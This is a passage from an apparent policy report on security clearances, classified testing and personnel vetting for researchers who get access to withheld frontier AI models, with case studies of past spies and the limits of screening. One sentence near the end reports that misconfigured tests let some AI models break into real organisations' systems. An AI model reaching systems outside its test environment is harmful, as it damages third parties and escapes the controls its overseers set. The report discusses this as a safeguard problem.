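Some universities do not allow secret research on campus, because they want to publish their findings and let students of any nationality take part. A university with such a ban could still hold a facility clearance if it were non-possessing and sent its researchers to work elsewhere, provided its own policy allowed that. Its president and perhaps some trustees would still count as key managers whom DCSA must clear or the board must exclude.

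Other universities have put classified work in separate laboratories away from the main campus, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. If such a laboratory is legally a branch of the university, the university needs a clearance at least as high as the laboratory's. If it is a separate subsidiary, DCSA examines the two separately and may decide that the university needs no clearance.

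Universities don't fit easily into a process designed for companies. At the March 2026 meeting, the same industry representative urged DCSA to rethink how it analyses universities' structure and not to force them through a copy of the corporate process. Creating a new laboratory would also be excessive for a professor who wants to test one model.

### Using another organisation's clearance

An individual can avoid the organisational review by working as a consultant to a cleared contractor. The contractor can request a clearance for a consultant it pays directly, and treats the consultant as its own employee for security purposes. The consultant may see classified material only on the contractor's premises or during authorised visits. The contractor can't request clearances for a subcontractor's employees, so a non-profit's staff would each have to sign up as individual consultants. A researcher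 who works through a one-person company might not qualify either, since Tully Legal's *Will DCSA Interpret the Newly Codified NISPOM to Exclude National Security* treats that as an open question.

This route would suit an evaluator with foreign directors or donors, because DCSA would not have to clear the evaluator itself. But the consultant couldn't discuss classified findings with uncleared colleagues, so it would be hard for those colleagues to check the work. The consultant must also work for the contractor, so if the contractor were the model's developer, the consultant would be working for the company whose model they were testing. Federal agencies can hire consultants directly under their own procedures, which would be a better arrangement for an evaluator concerned about independence.

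Small organisations may also be able to share secure infrastructure. According to ISOO, Section 874 of the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act set up a pilot in which small defence contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems. They don't have to build their own secure facilities, but under the general rule, an organisation would still need a clearance before its staff could see anything classified. For model testing, the provider would also need enough computing power to run a frontier model.

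ClearanceJobs reports that TurboFCL, a tool that helps organisations with the paperwork for a facility clearance, is opening its trial version to any applicant during 2026. Organisations that use it still need a sponsor.

An AI evaluator with classified work could copy any of these arrangements. Consulting for an agency is most practical when a test needs only one or two experts. Shared infrastructure would make more sense for a small US-run group that expects repeated classified work, and a separate laboratory suits a university with long-term contracts and the money to support one.

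An evaluator without classified work can still adopt some of the programme's practices through a private contract with a developer. It could name a security officer, write an insider-threat plan, inspect itself every year and keep a director with a conflict of interest away from sensitive results. The contract would not bring in DCSA's inspectors, so the developer and evaluator would have to agree on someone else to check that the evaluator kept its promises. There is some demand for vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts and leaders, includes it among its priorities. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

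## Can clearances be required for a model that is not classified?

The US government can't normally require a security clearance to use a commercial AI model. Clearances cover only classified information, and a model that a company trains with its own money is ordinarily unclassified. The government could try to classify the model, classify the test, or ask Congress for a new law. A developer could also require clearances in its contracts. Each of these could work in some cases, but none yet gives an independent researcher a dependable way to get a clearance for studying a commercial model.

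### Classifying the model

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying information. An official must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of several listed categories, which include scientific and technological matters related to national security. A powerful model might meet both conditions. It would have more difficulty meeting a third, which limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government.

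The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it. No agency originates a model that a private company builds for its own customers, so the government's power to regulate the company would not seem to be enough to give it control of the model. The rules for cleared contractors follow the same principle. The government can classify something a contractor develops on its own account only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

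An agency could therefore classify a model it had paid for, or a version a developer had trained on classified data. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on the use of AI in national security, allows agencies to deploy customised versions of commercial models. If an agency customised one with secret intelligence reports, a researcher would need a clearance to test that version. The developer's original model would stay unclassified, and so would any research on it.

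Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid classification. They could not sell a classified model to ordinary customers or let uncleared employees work on it. If Mythos had been classified, Anthropic's partners would have needed cleared staff to use it to find thousands of software flaws. Presidents have replaced the order several times, and a president could rewrite it to cover more private information, but a developer that objected could challenge the new version in court.

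### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition applies no matter who owns the information. On the government's reading, a private physicist who works out a bomb design at home has produced Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

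The courts have not settled whether that reading is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing a journalist's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided the question.

The same question could come up if a model were able to write out an accurate weapon design. The Act predates such models and doesn't settle whether weights count as weapons data when nobody can read the design directly from them. If they do, every employee with access to the weights would need Energy Department authorisation, and the developer could not lawfully release the model. A narrower reading would cover only the dangerous answers. Even the broad reading would not apply to most withheld models, because the Act doesn't cover software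 flaws or viruses.

Nuclear secrecy more immediately limits who can do the testing. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear bomb, a tester needs to know how real ones work, and much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. Anthropic has worked on these tests since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. A researcher without an L or Q authorisation can measure how readily a model answers nuclear questions, but often can't tell whether the answers are right.

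### Ordinary models on classified computers

Staff at the US national laboratories already use frontier models on classified systems. Anyone who does so needs a clearance because of the system, even if the public can use much the same model through ChatGPT. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. It added that some of its researchers, who held clearances, would advise on work related to nuclear security.

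These scientists mostly use the model for their own research, so the arrangement is not a programme for checking the model's safety. But it shows that a developer can provide a frontier model to a government site without the model becoming classified. In principle, a developer could lend a withheld model to a national laboratory and let cleared outsiders study it there. The laboratory would still need a genuine government reason for doing the study on a classified system.

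### Classified tests

The government can more easily classify its own test than a company's model. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, national security agencies are building a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. They use it to identify "covered frontier models", a term with no public definition. Developers that choose to take part give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to their first trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set the period at 90 days.

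Because the government owns the benchmark, it can keep the questions and detailed results secret without claiming any rights over the model. People need a clearance to help run the classified test, but not to test the same model in other ways. An outside researcher could study a model for months and still be unable to check why the government decided it was dangerous.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the leading role. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper argues that nobody outside the process can catch errors. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that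 many details remained confidential.

As a remedy, the Federation of American Scientists proposes giving part of the assessment to federally funded research and development centres. These are privately run organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term research for the government. Several already have secure facilities and experience of both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the government funds them, and they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark, so an assessor from one of these centres would be more independent of the developer than of the NSA.

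The order also leaves open who counts as a "trusted partner" and so gets a model early. It currently has no public criteria, so a research group can't look up how to qualify, and the status seems designed mainly for companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to publish criteria based on what each partner would do with the model. Depending on how the agency wrote them, such criteria could admit researchers without requiring a clearance.

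The Commerce Department also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and some of the testing is classified. Its staff work with specialists from elsewhere in government. A taskforce the institute set up in November 2024 included experts from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. An academic could join such work if one of these bodies hired them and sponsored their clearance, but they would then be testing the model for the government.

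Classified testing may expand. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the NSA and the heads of defence and intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, "at appropriate classification levels". It also called for a test range where agencies could try out AI systems for national security.

### What a developer can demand by contract

A developer owns its model and can largely choose who uses it, so it could require outside researchers to already hold a Secret clearance. This would favour former officials and defence contractors over most academics, and a clearance isn't evidence that someone can test an AI model.

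The developer also couldn't get new people cleared for this purpose, even if it held a facility clearance for other government work, because the rules forbid contractors from building a pool of cleared people for possible later use. For paid jobs, requiring a clearance may also conflict with US law, because a clearance normally requires citizenship and employers generally can't hire only citizens unless another law or a government contract requires it.

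Developers can instead borrow the government's methods and run the checks themselves. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which concerns foreign employees, suggests matching the checks to the harm each person's access could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about their ties to certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face something closer to the government's 13 guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

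A developer could apply the same scale to outside researchers without needing a sponsor, a classified contract or an Act of Congress, but private checks find less. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. A company can't search intelligence files, and someone who lies on its questionnaire may lose a job or a research visit, whereas lying to federal investigators can be a crime.

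### California's limits on private checks

State law restricts how companies run these checks, and most frontier developers are headquartered in California. Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses another company to investigate a candidate must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the candidate's written permission. The candidate also has the right to request a copy of the report.

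These rules are a problem for a company that suspects a candidate of working for a foreign intelligence service. Just Security cites testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. A real spy could learn from the report what the investigators had noticed and missed.

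On this description, the law lets an employer investigate a candidate but not keep the investigation secret from them. This helps innocent candidates, because an investigator can confuse two people with the same name or mistake an ordinary academic friendship for something worse, and a candidate who can read the report can correct the error.

Just Security suggests two remedies. In the first, the government would do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the findings, and give the developer only a recommendation about access. In the second, Congress would override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law unchanged. Either remedy would make it easier to investigate a suspected spy, but it could also leave a rejected candidate without any explanation, unless the government or Congress added a way to contest the result.

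It is less clear how the California rules would apply to outside researchers, because the requirements that Just Security describes cover reports for employment purposes. An embedded evaluator paid by the developer might count as a candidate for employment, but a professor visiting for two weeks at a university's expense probably would not. A developer would need legal advice on each arrangement, and might find it simplest to give every researcher the same notice and right to see the report.

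### Government help for willing companies

In NSPM-11, President Trump directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", as well as sharing threat intelligence and testing companies' defences. He didn't specify the vetting help, which could be advice on writing a questionnaire, a search of government databases or a full investigation.

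The memorandum doesn't extend clearances to unclassified work. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and with whatever money Congress provides, and it gives nobody a right to receive help. The vetting provision doesn't specify whose staff the agencies may vet. A company whose business is testing models might qualify as a private-sector partner, but a university or a non-profit would fit the wording less easily.

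The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. It is hard to tell from public reporting whether they have vetted anyone for a developer since then. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation from late November into how the companies protect themselves. OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and it described its personnel vetting as strict. The companies took these measures themselves, although agencies could be helping them privately.

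The companies do have reason to want help. Anthropic has warned investors that people try to get jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states might put pressure on staff after they join. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October after he allegedly hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Government files might help expose a false identity, but they would be less useful against someone who decided to spy after joining, unless the checks continued.

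A system that depends on cooperation can also break down when a company and the government are in dispute. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that Trump later ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If outside researchers had needed federal vetting to work on Anthropic's models, a dispute like this could have stopped their work too.

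Another provision of NSPM-11 could matter more to outsiders. It gave the Office of Personnel Management, which sets civil service hiring policy, the same 120 days to start work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. An agency that called on these experts for classified work could sponsor their clearances in the ordinary way. But the agency would choose the work, so the reserve would be a better fit for researchers who want to help the government than for those with research questions of their own.

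### Clearances for a developer's staff

Gekker and colleagues make a more detailed proposal, in which the government would help AI companies vet employees and contractors who handle model weights, training data, source code or new training methods. Under this proposal, the government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance.

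They argue that AI developers now face the same threats as defence contractors but have weaker defences. They cite North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at US companies, and the Google trade-secrets case, which has since ended in a conviction. They also point out that developers without cleared staff can't receive classified warnings that might help them catch spies. Clearances for receiving these warnings fit the existing rules well, because the warnings are classified. A few cleared people on a company's security team could receive them, so the model's researchers wouldn't need clearances.

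The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness, and it was not among the ten priorities they scored as most important. Several of those ten, such as tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, would protect a model even from people who had passed every check.

The two versions differ from each other, and from a developer's own checks, in ways that would matter to the person under investigation.

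| | Formal clearance | Government check without a clearance | Developer's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person's work have to involve classified information? | Yes, under present rules | No | No |
| Who holds the findings? | The government | The government, if it gives the developer only a recommendation | The developer or its screening company |
| What can a rejected person do? | Get a statement of reasons and contest it | Depends on the rules that the government or Congress writes | In California, request a copy of an outside company's report for employment |

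The check without a clearance fits an unclassified model better. It would avoid pretending that a commercial product is a state secret, and the government could limit it to the risks that developers can't investigate themselves. However, its legal basis is less settled. Gekker and colleagues call for statutory authority, standard criteria for deciding which companies must take part, and protection for any trade secrets those companies reveal. Existing law may allow agencies to give volunteers some help, as NSPM-11 assumes, but a compulsory scheme would need a firmer legal basis.

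### Outside researchers

The proposal covers a developer's employees and contractors. That could include an embedded evaluator who signs a contract with the developer, but not a researcher at a university or an independent testing group who has no such contract. Rewording the proposal would not be enough to cover these researchers.

An employee's interests are tied to the company that requests the check, but an outside researcher may be there to find fault with that company. If the developer were the only one who could request a check, it could keep out an unwelcome critic without giving a reason, by never requesting one. An agency or an independent body could make the request instead, but it would need the authority and money to do so.

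Outside researchers also move between developers more often. Someone who tests models from three developers in a year would not want three investigations, so the developers would have to agree to accept one result. Government agencies have an imperfect system for accepting each other's formal clearances. A new kind of check would need its own shared records, and somebody would have to decide how long a result stayed valid after a project ended.

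The check may also be deeper than the work warrants. An engineer who expects to spend years at a company might accept questions about debts, drug use and foreign friends, but a professor who wants to run one two-week experiment might give up and study a public model instead. The deeper government check is easier to justify for someone who will handle weights or edit a model.

### A new law

Congress could require vetting for access to certain models without classifying them. It already requires people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins to pass a federal security check. The government can also use export controls to limit access to an unclassified model, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but those rules depend mainly on a person's nationality and immigration status.

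A vetting law would have to define which models it covered, and defining them by capability is harder than listing germs. A definition based on computing power or test scores might soon cover models that anyone could download. Congress would also have to decide which kinds of access required vetting, who could request it, and how a rejected researcher could appeal. A law that covered only access to copyable weights would affect few people and protect what a thief would most want to steal. Extending it to ordinary queries would affect far more research, and researchers might challenge it as a restriction on free speech.

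Gekker and colleagues suggest Section 1627 of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2026 as a possible starting point. It covers security requirements, including protection against insiders, for companies that supply AI to the Defense Department. A law based on defence contracts wouldn't cover a developer that had none, and it wouldn't by itself give outside researchers a way to get access.

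Such a law looks unlikely soon. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders have asked for it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In October 2026 he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who has said it will look at existing law and weigh what Congress could do. Clayton's office also oversees clearance policy, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management is a vice chair, so the group has the right people to design a vetting scheme if it wants one. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force has 120 days to deliver a report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models.

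## What does security vetting catch, and what does it miss?

Security vetting works best against problems that already exist when a person applies, such as a false identity, heavy debts or a hidden tie to a foreign government. It works less well against people who become disloyal later, and most known American spies with clearances seem to have decided to spy only after they were cleared. It does almost nothing to prevent stolen passwords or honest mistakes.

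### What government checks can find

Gekker and colleagues argue that a commercial background check can't show an AI company whether someone's money troubles leave them open to blackmail, or whether they are in touch with a foreign intelligence service. Government investigators look into both.

Research on spies gives some support for asking about these subjects. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 Americans who had spied, using public information collected by PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre. At least 39 percent had debts that made them willing to sell secrets, and at least 44 percent had foreign attachments such as relatives or business partners abroad. At least 27 percent used illegal drugs, and the same share drank too much.

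Vetting may also deter people from applying if they expect investigators to take their fingerprints and question their former neighbours. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the people who stayed away.

Fear of vetting can also push someone towards espionage. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, had access to secrets about stealth technology when his marriage failed and his debts piled up. His five-year reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared that the government would discover the debts and revoke his clearance, which would cost him his job. In 1984 he tried to raise money by selling documents to the Soviets. The FBI intercepted him, and he received two life sentences.

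### Would a clearance have stopped these two thefts of trust?

Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote jobs at US companies. Some relied on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's computers running so that the worker appears to be in the country.

A clearance process would probably have stopped most of the North Korean impostors, because it checks fingerprints and proof of citizenship. An impostor can learn a stranger's date of birth but would struggle to get that stranger's old colleagues to vouch for them in the interviews that higher clearance levels require. But a company could catch many impostors without a clearance process, by meeting applicants in person and inspecting their original documents. The North Korean cases are therefore better evidence for careful identity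 checks than for questions about debts and drugs.

The Google trade-secrets case is harder. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and by early 2023, while still working for Google, he was setting up his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

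Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes Ding as a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019. The citizenship rule would normally have kept him from getting a clearance, but it would also have excluded honest Google engineers who were Chinese nationals.

Suppose instead that Ding had been a US citizen with the same career. An investigation in 2019 could not have found business ties that he formed three years later. Continuous vetting might have picked up trips to China or unusual payments. He would also have had to report his outside work, but he hid two companies from his employer and would probably have hidden them from the government too.

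Cleared people sometimes lie in these reports. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, had an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. When he had to disclose his foreign contacts, he gave a masculine version of her name. Google would have had a better chance of catching Ding early by noticing that he was uploading confidential files to a personal account.

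### The record of American spies

PERSEREC's later study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people and a wider range of offences. Besides traditional spies, it includes people who leaked secrets to the press, acted as unregistered foreign agents, broke export laws or stole trade secrets. About two-thirds (138 people) held a security clearance when they began.

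| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance at the start | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Passed information to someone | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Kept going for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
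| Resentment, usually over work, was the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Coercion was the only or main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The high share of clearance holders shows that a clearance doesn't guarantee that someone won't spy. It doesn't show that vetting is useless, because people without clearances seldom have secrets to sell, and the database can't include anyone who would have become a spy but failed the vetting. The share with clearances has fallen, partly because Herbig counted more kinds of offences in recent years, including some that don't involve classified information.

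The 62 people who certainly had no clearance got information in other ways. A third of them had an accomplice with access, such as a husband or a business partner. Ten used secrets they remembered from an earlier job, and five stole classified material. A developer that vets an outside researcher would face similar risks from people close to the researcher and from what the researcher remembers after the project ends.

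Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to spy. Most spies decide to do it later, when an opportunity coincides with a need for money or a change in their lives. At least 27 percent of the 150 spies they studied had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. They concluded that the government put too much effort into vetting new applicants and should do more to check people who already had access. The move to continuous vetting follows that advice.

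The exceptions were very damaging. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an academic, and told him to look for a Washington job that gave him access to secrets. He became an analyst at the State Department, got a Top Secret clearance and spied for about three decades with his wife's help. Cuba also recruited Marta Velazquez while she was a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. The two women travelled secretly to Cuba for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years and became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. A foreign service could recruit a promising AI researcher at university in the same way, long before any developer vetted them.

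Vetting also missed at least six of the 150 while they were spying. They were screened during that time and kept their clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff say the process was never designed to uncover spying already under way.

Eighty percent of the 150 spies had at least one problem that the government's adjudicative guidelines cover. But the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether spies have these problems more often than loyal people do. Many loyal people have debts, drink too much or have relatives abroad, so these problems can't by themselves predict who will spy. The information also came mostly from press coverage, and reporters look much harder at a famous spy's private life than at an obscure one's.

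Investigators can look for money troubles in bank and credit records, but motives such as resentment and divided loyalty leave fewer traces. Many clearance questions concern whether somebody could blackmail the applicant, yet coercion was not the main motive for anyone in the database who began spying after 1979. This may be because vetting kept out the people who were easiest to blackmail, or because blackmail was never a common way to recruit Americans.

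**How the government caught them.** Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each period. This is only a rough guide, because agencies often keep their methods secret, but it suggests that the government relies heavily on both even after vetting everyone involved.

### Ames, Snowden and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Of the spies in Herbig's study who began in the 1980s, he was the only one to make a million dollars or more. He drank heavily, and he paid cash for a house he couldn't have afforded on his salary. He also passed two polygraphs while he was spying. The FBI arrested him in 1994. The CIA was too slow to act on these warning signs, even though vetting is supposed to cover both money and alcohol.

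Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and worked on the National Security Agency's computer systems as a contractor. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents, saying he objected to mass surveillance. Better questions about debt or foreign relatives would not have revealed that motive. The agency could have limited the damage by restricting what one systems administrator could reach and copy, so it failed at least as much in enforcing need to know as in clearing him.

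Jack Teixeira was a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a technical support job and a Top Secret clearance. He shared classified documents with friends on Discord, a chat service, until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. His supervisors had already caught him taking notes on intelligence and looking at material unrelated to his job. They told him to stop, but an Air Force investigation later found that some members of his unit had deliberately failed to report everything they knew.

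The same thing had happened in Berlin 40 years earlier. Jeffrey Carney, an unhappy Air Force sergeant, told his supervisors, "You need to take my clearance." He would have been hard to replace, so they recommended counselling and let him keep his access. He started meeting East German agents and gave them highly classified information for the next six years. Continuous vetting might not have helped in either case, because it relies on databases and the warning signs were in conversations at work.

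An AI developer could have the same trouble with an embedded evaluator. The evaluator's colleagues may not know whom to tell about odd behaviour, and the developer may not want to lose a rare expert or seem to punish a critic. A clearance can't solve these management problems.

### Why it is hard to screen for something rare

Very few cleared people become spies. In Herbig's study, 37 of the people who began spying between 1990 and 2015 had clearances, or fewer than two a year. Slightly more than 4 million people held clearances in fiscal year 2016, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government. There must be other spies whom nobody has caught or made public, but even ten times as many would be a tiny share of cleared people.

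When hostile people are this rare, even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers apply for access to a withheld model and two of them are hostile. The screen catches half of the hostile applicants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would catch one hostile applicant, miss the other and wrongly flag about 50 innocent people. Only about 2 percent of the people flagged would be hostile.

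Passing the screen would be only limited evidence that an applicant is safe. It would lower the chance that they are hostile from one in 500 to about one in 950. Roughly halving the risk may well justify vetting researchers who would get copyable model weights. The case is weaker for ordinary queries, where the developer would turn away just as many innocent researchers to prevent less harm.

The result depends heavily on how many applicants are hostile, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI researchers. Frontier models are valuable, so foreign intelligence services might make an unusual effort to place people near them. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants were hostile, the same screen would catch ten and wrongly flag 49, so about one in six people flagged would be a real threat.

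In its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the US National Research Council made a similar calculation for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, they would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If they set it so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

| Illustration | People screened | Hostile | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
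|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting, when hostile applicants are rare | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | About 50 |
| Vetting, when they are ten times as common | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 49 |
| Polygraph, set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 |
| Polygraph, set to spare innocent people | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

Making the test stricter also fails more innocent people, so to avoid this trade-off examiners need a more accurate test or a second check that uses different evidence. In the first illustration, a second check that cleared nine out of ten of the innocent people who failed would leave about five false alarms. Adjudication and appeals already work somewhat like this second check, but any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, so some innocent people will still be denied clearance.

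A polygraph can help catch a spy, but it can also identify a risk too late to prevent harm. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia, failed a routine test in October 1995. That prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him a year later. Edward Lee Howard also failed a CIA polygraph, but he had already learned some of the agency's secrets. The CIA dismissed him before he could take up a post in Moscow, and in revenge he sold those secrets to the Soviet Union and then defected there.

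Refusal rates are a poor measure of how well vetting works. Agencies refuse people for unpaid taxes or cannabis use as well as for suspicious foreign ties, and they never find out what a rejected applicant would have done with access. A high rate could mean that vetting is effective or that it is too strict.

Alerts from continuous vetting are hard to interpret for the same reason. In late 2025 the system produced roughly one alert worth acting on per hundred people, but an arrest or a bad debt can trigger an alert, so most presumably had nothing to do with spying. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many alerts led an agency to remove someone's access, and how many people who later betrayed secrets had never triggered one.

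### Vetting as one layer of security

Supporters of vetting can reply that it is meant to work alongside other measures. A screen that halves the number of hostile people is useful if those measures limit what the ones who get through can do. Gekker and colleagues want developers to combine vetting with strict limits on what each person can see, and to check people again when their access changes. They also cite a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights that prioritized reducing the number of people with access.

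After 2013, the government cut the number of clearance holders by about 20 percent in three years. POGO attributes the cut to the Snowden leaks, a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, and repeated cases of incomplete or fraudulent background checks. Those checks show that vetting can fail even under sensible rules when an investigator doesn't do the work.

This reply is convincing when applied to the people with the deepest access. A hostile person who gets through vetting can do far less harm if they can't copy the weights. The layers can also cover each other's weaknesses, since vetting examines a person's past and monitoring can reveal what they are doing now.

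A clearance would add little if a researcher can only send queries through an interface that records everything and blocks bulk copying, because those controls already provide most of the protection. Vetting can also weaken other safeguards. Colleagues may watch a cleared person less closely because they assume the government has already determined that the person can be trusted.

Hurel and colleagues' taskforce takes a more cautious approach. It recommends, among other things, designing systems on the expectation that an attacker will get in ("assume breach"), giving each person only the access their work requires, and ending that access on a fixed date. These measures limit the harm from a dishonest researcher or from someone who has stolen an honest researcher's password.

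### Stolen logins and honest mistakes

Vetting can help a developer judge whether to trust an account's owner, but it can't show who is using the account. Hurel and colleagues list compromised login details as a separate risk from model theft, partly because the rightful user may have done nothing wrong. A researcher with a clean record can fall for a fake login page, and a team can routinely share one password.

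The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its programme for approved partners. The group, whose members talked in a private Discord channel, got in by guessing the model's web address.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get access. The group guessed the address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group reportedly kept using Mythos, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out in April. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

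There is no particular reason to think better vetting would have kept this contractor out. According to the published account, the group didn't use the model to attack anyone, and someone who is merely curious may have no debts, foreign handlers or criminal record for an investigator to find. Checks on the contractor also wouldn't have covered the rest of the group. Anthropic could have done more by requiring more than a correct guess at the address to open the model, and by watching for users it didn't recognise.

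A vendor's bad practices can also undermine vetting. In 1985 Randy Jeffries worked as a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed classified hearings. The company was cleared for secret work, but it had lied to government auditors about its procedures. Jeffries had a history of drug problems and no clearance, yet his job included tearing up classified papers. He took some home and offered them to the Soviets. A developer that relies on a vendor's assurances could be misled in the same way as the auditors.

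Other failures involve no disloyalty. In 2026, misconfigured cybersecurity tests let some of Anthropic's models break into the systems of real organisations. A tester with the highest clearance could have made the same mistake. To prevent such accidents, testers need to isolate the test environment, have someone else check the settings and stop the test if the model reaches anything outside that environment. Vetting might exclude a person with a long history of mishandling sensitive information, but most people who make a serious technical mistake have no such history.

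### How vetting does against the five dangers

Vetting protects against some of the five main dangers of outside access better than others. The ratings below are judgements based on these cases and assume a full investigation followed by continuous checks.

| Danger | How much vetting helps | Main reason | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Moderately | It can expose impostors and existing foreign ties, but one person who turns later could still take everything | Storage that prevents copying, even by trusted people |
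| Leaks of company secrets | Moderately | People carry secrets in their heads, so a developer has to rely partly on their character | Limits on what each researcher learns |
| Misuse of the model's abilities | A little | Identity and criminal checks may put off some attackers, but a curious or newly hostile user can pass | Individual logins and records of use |
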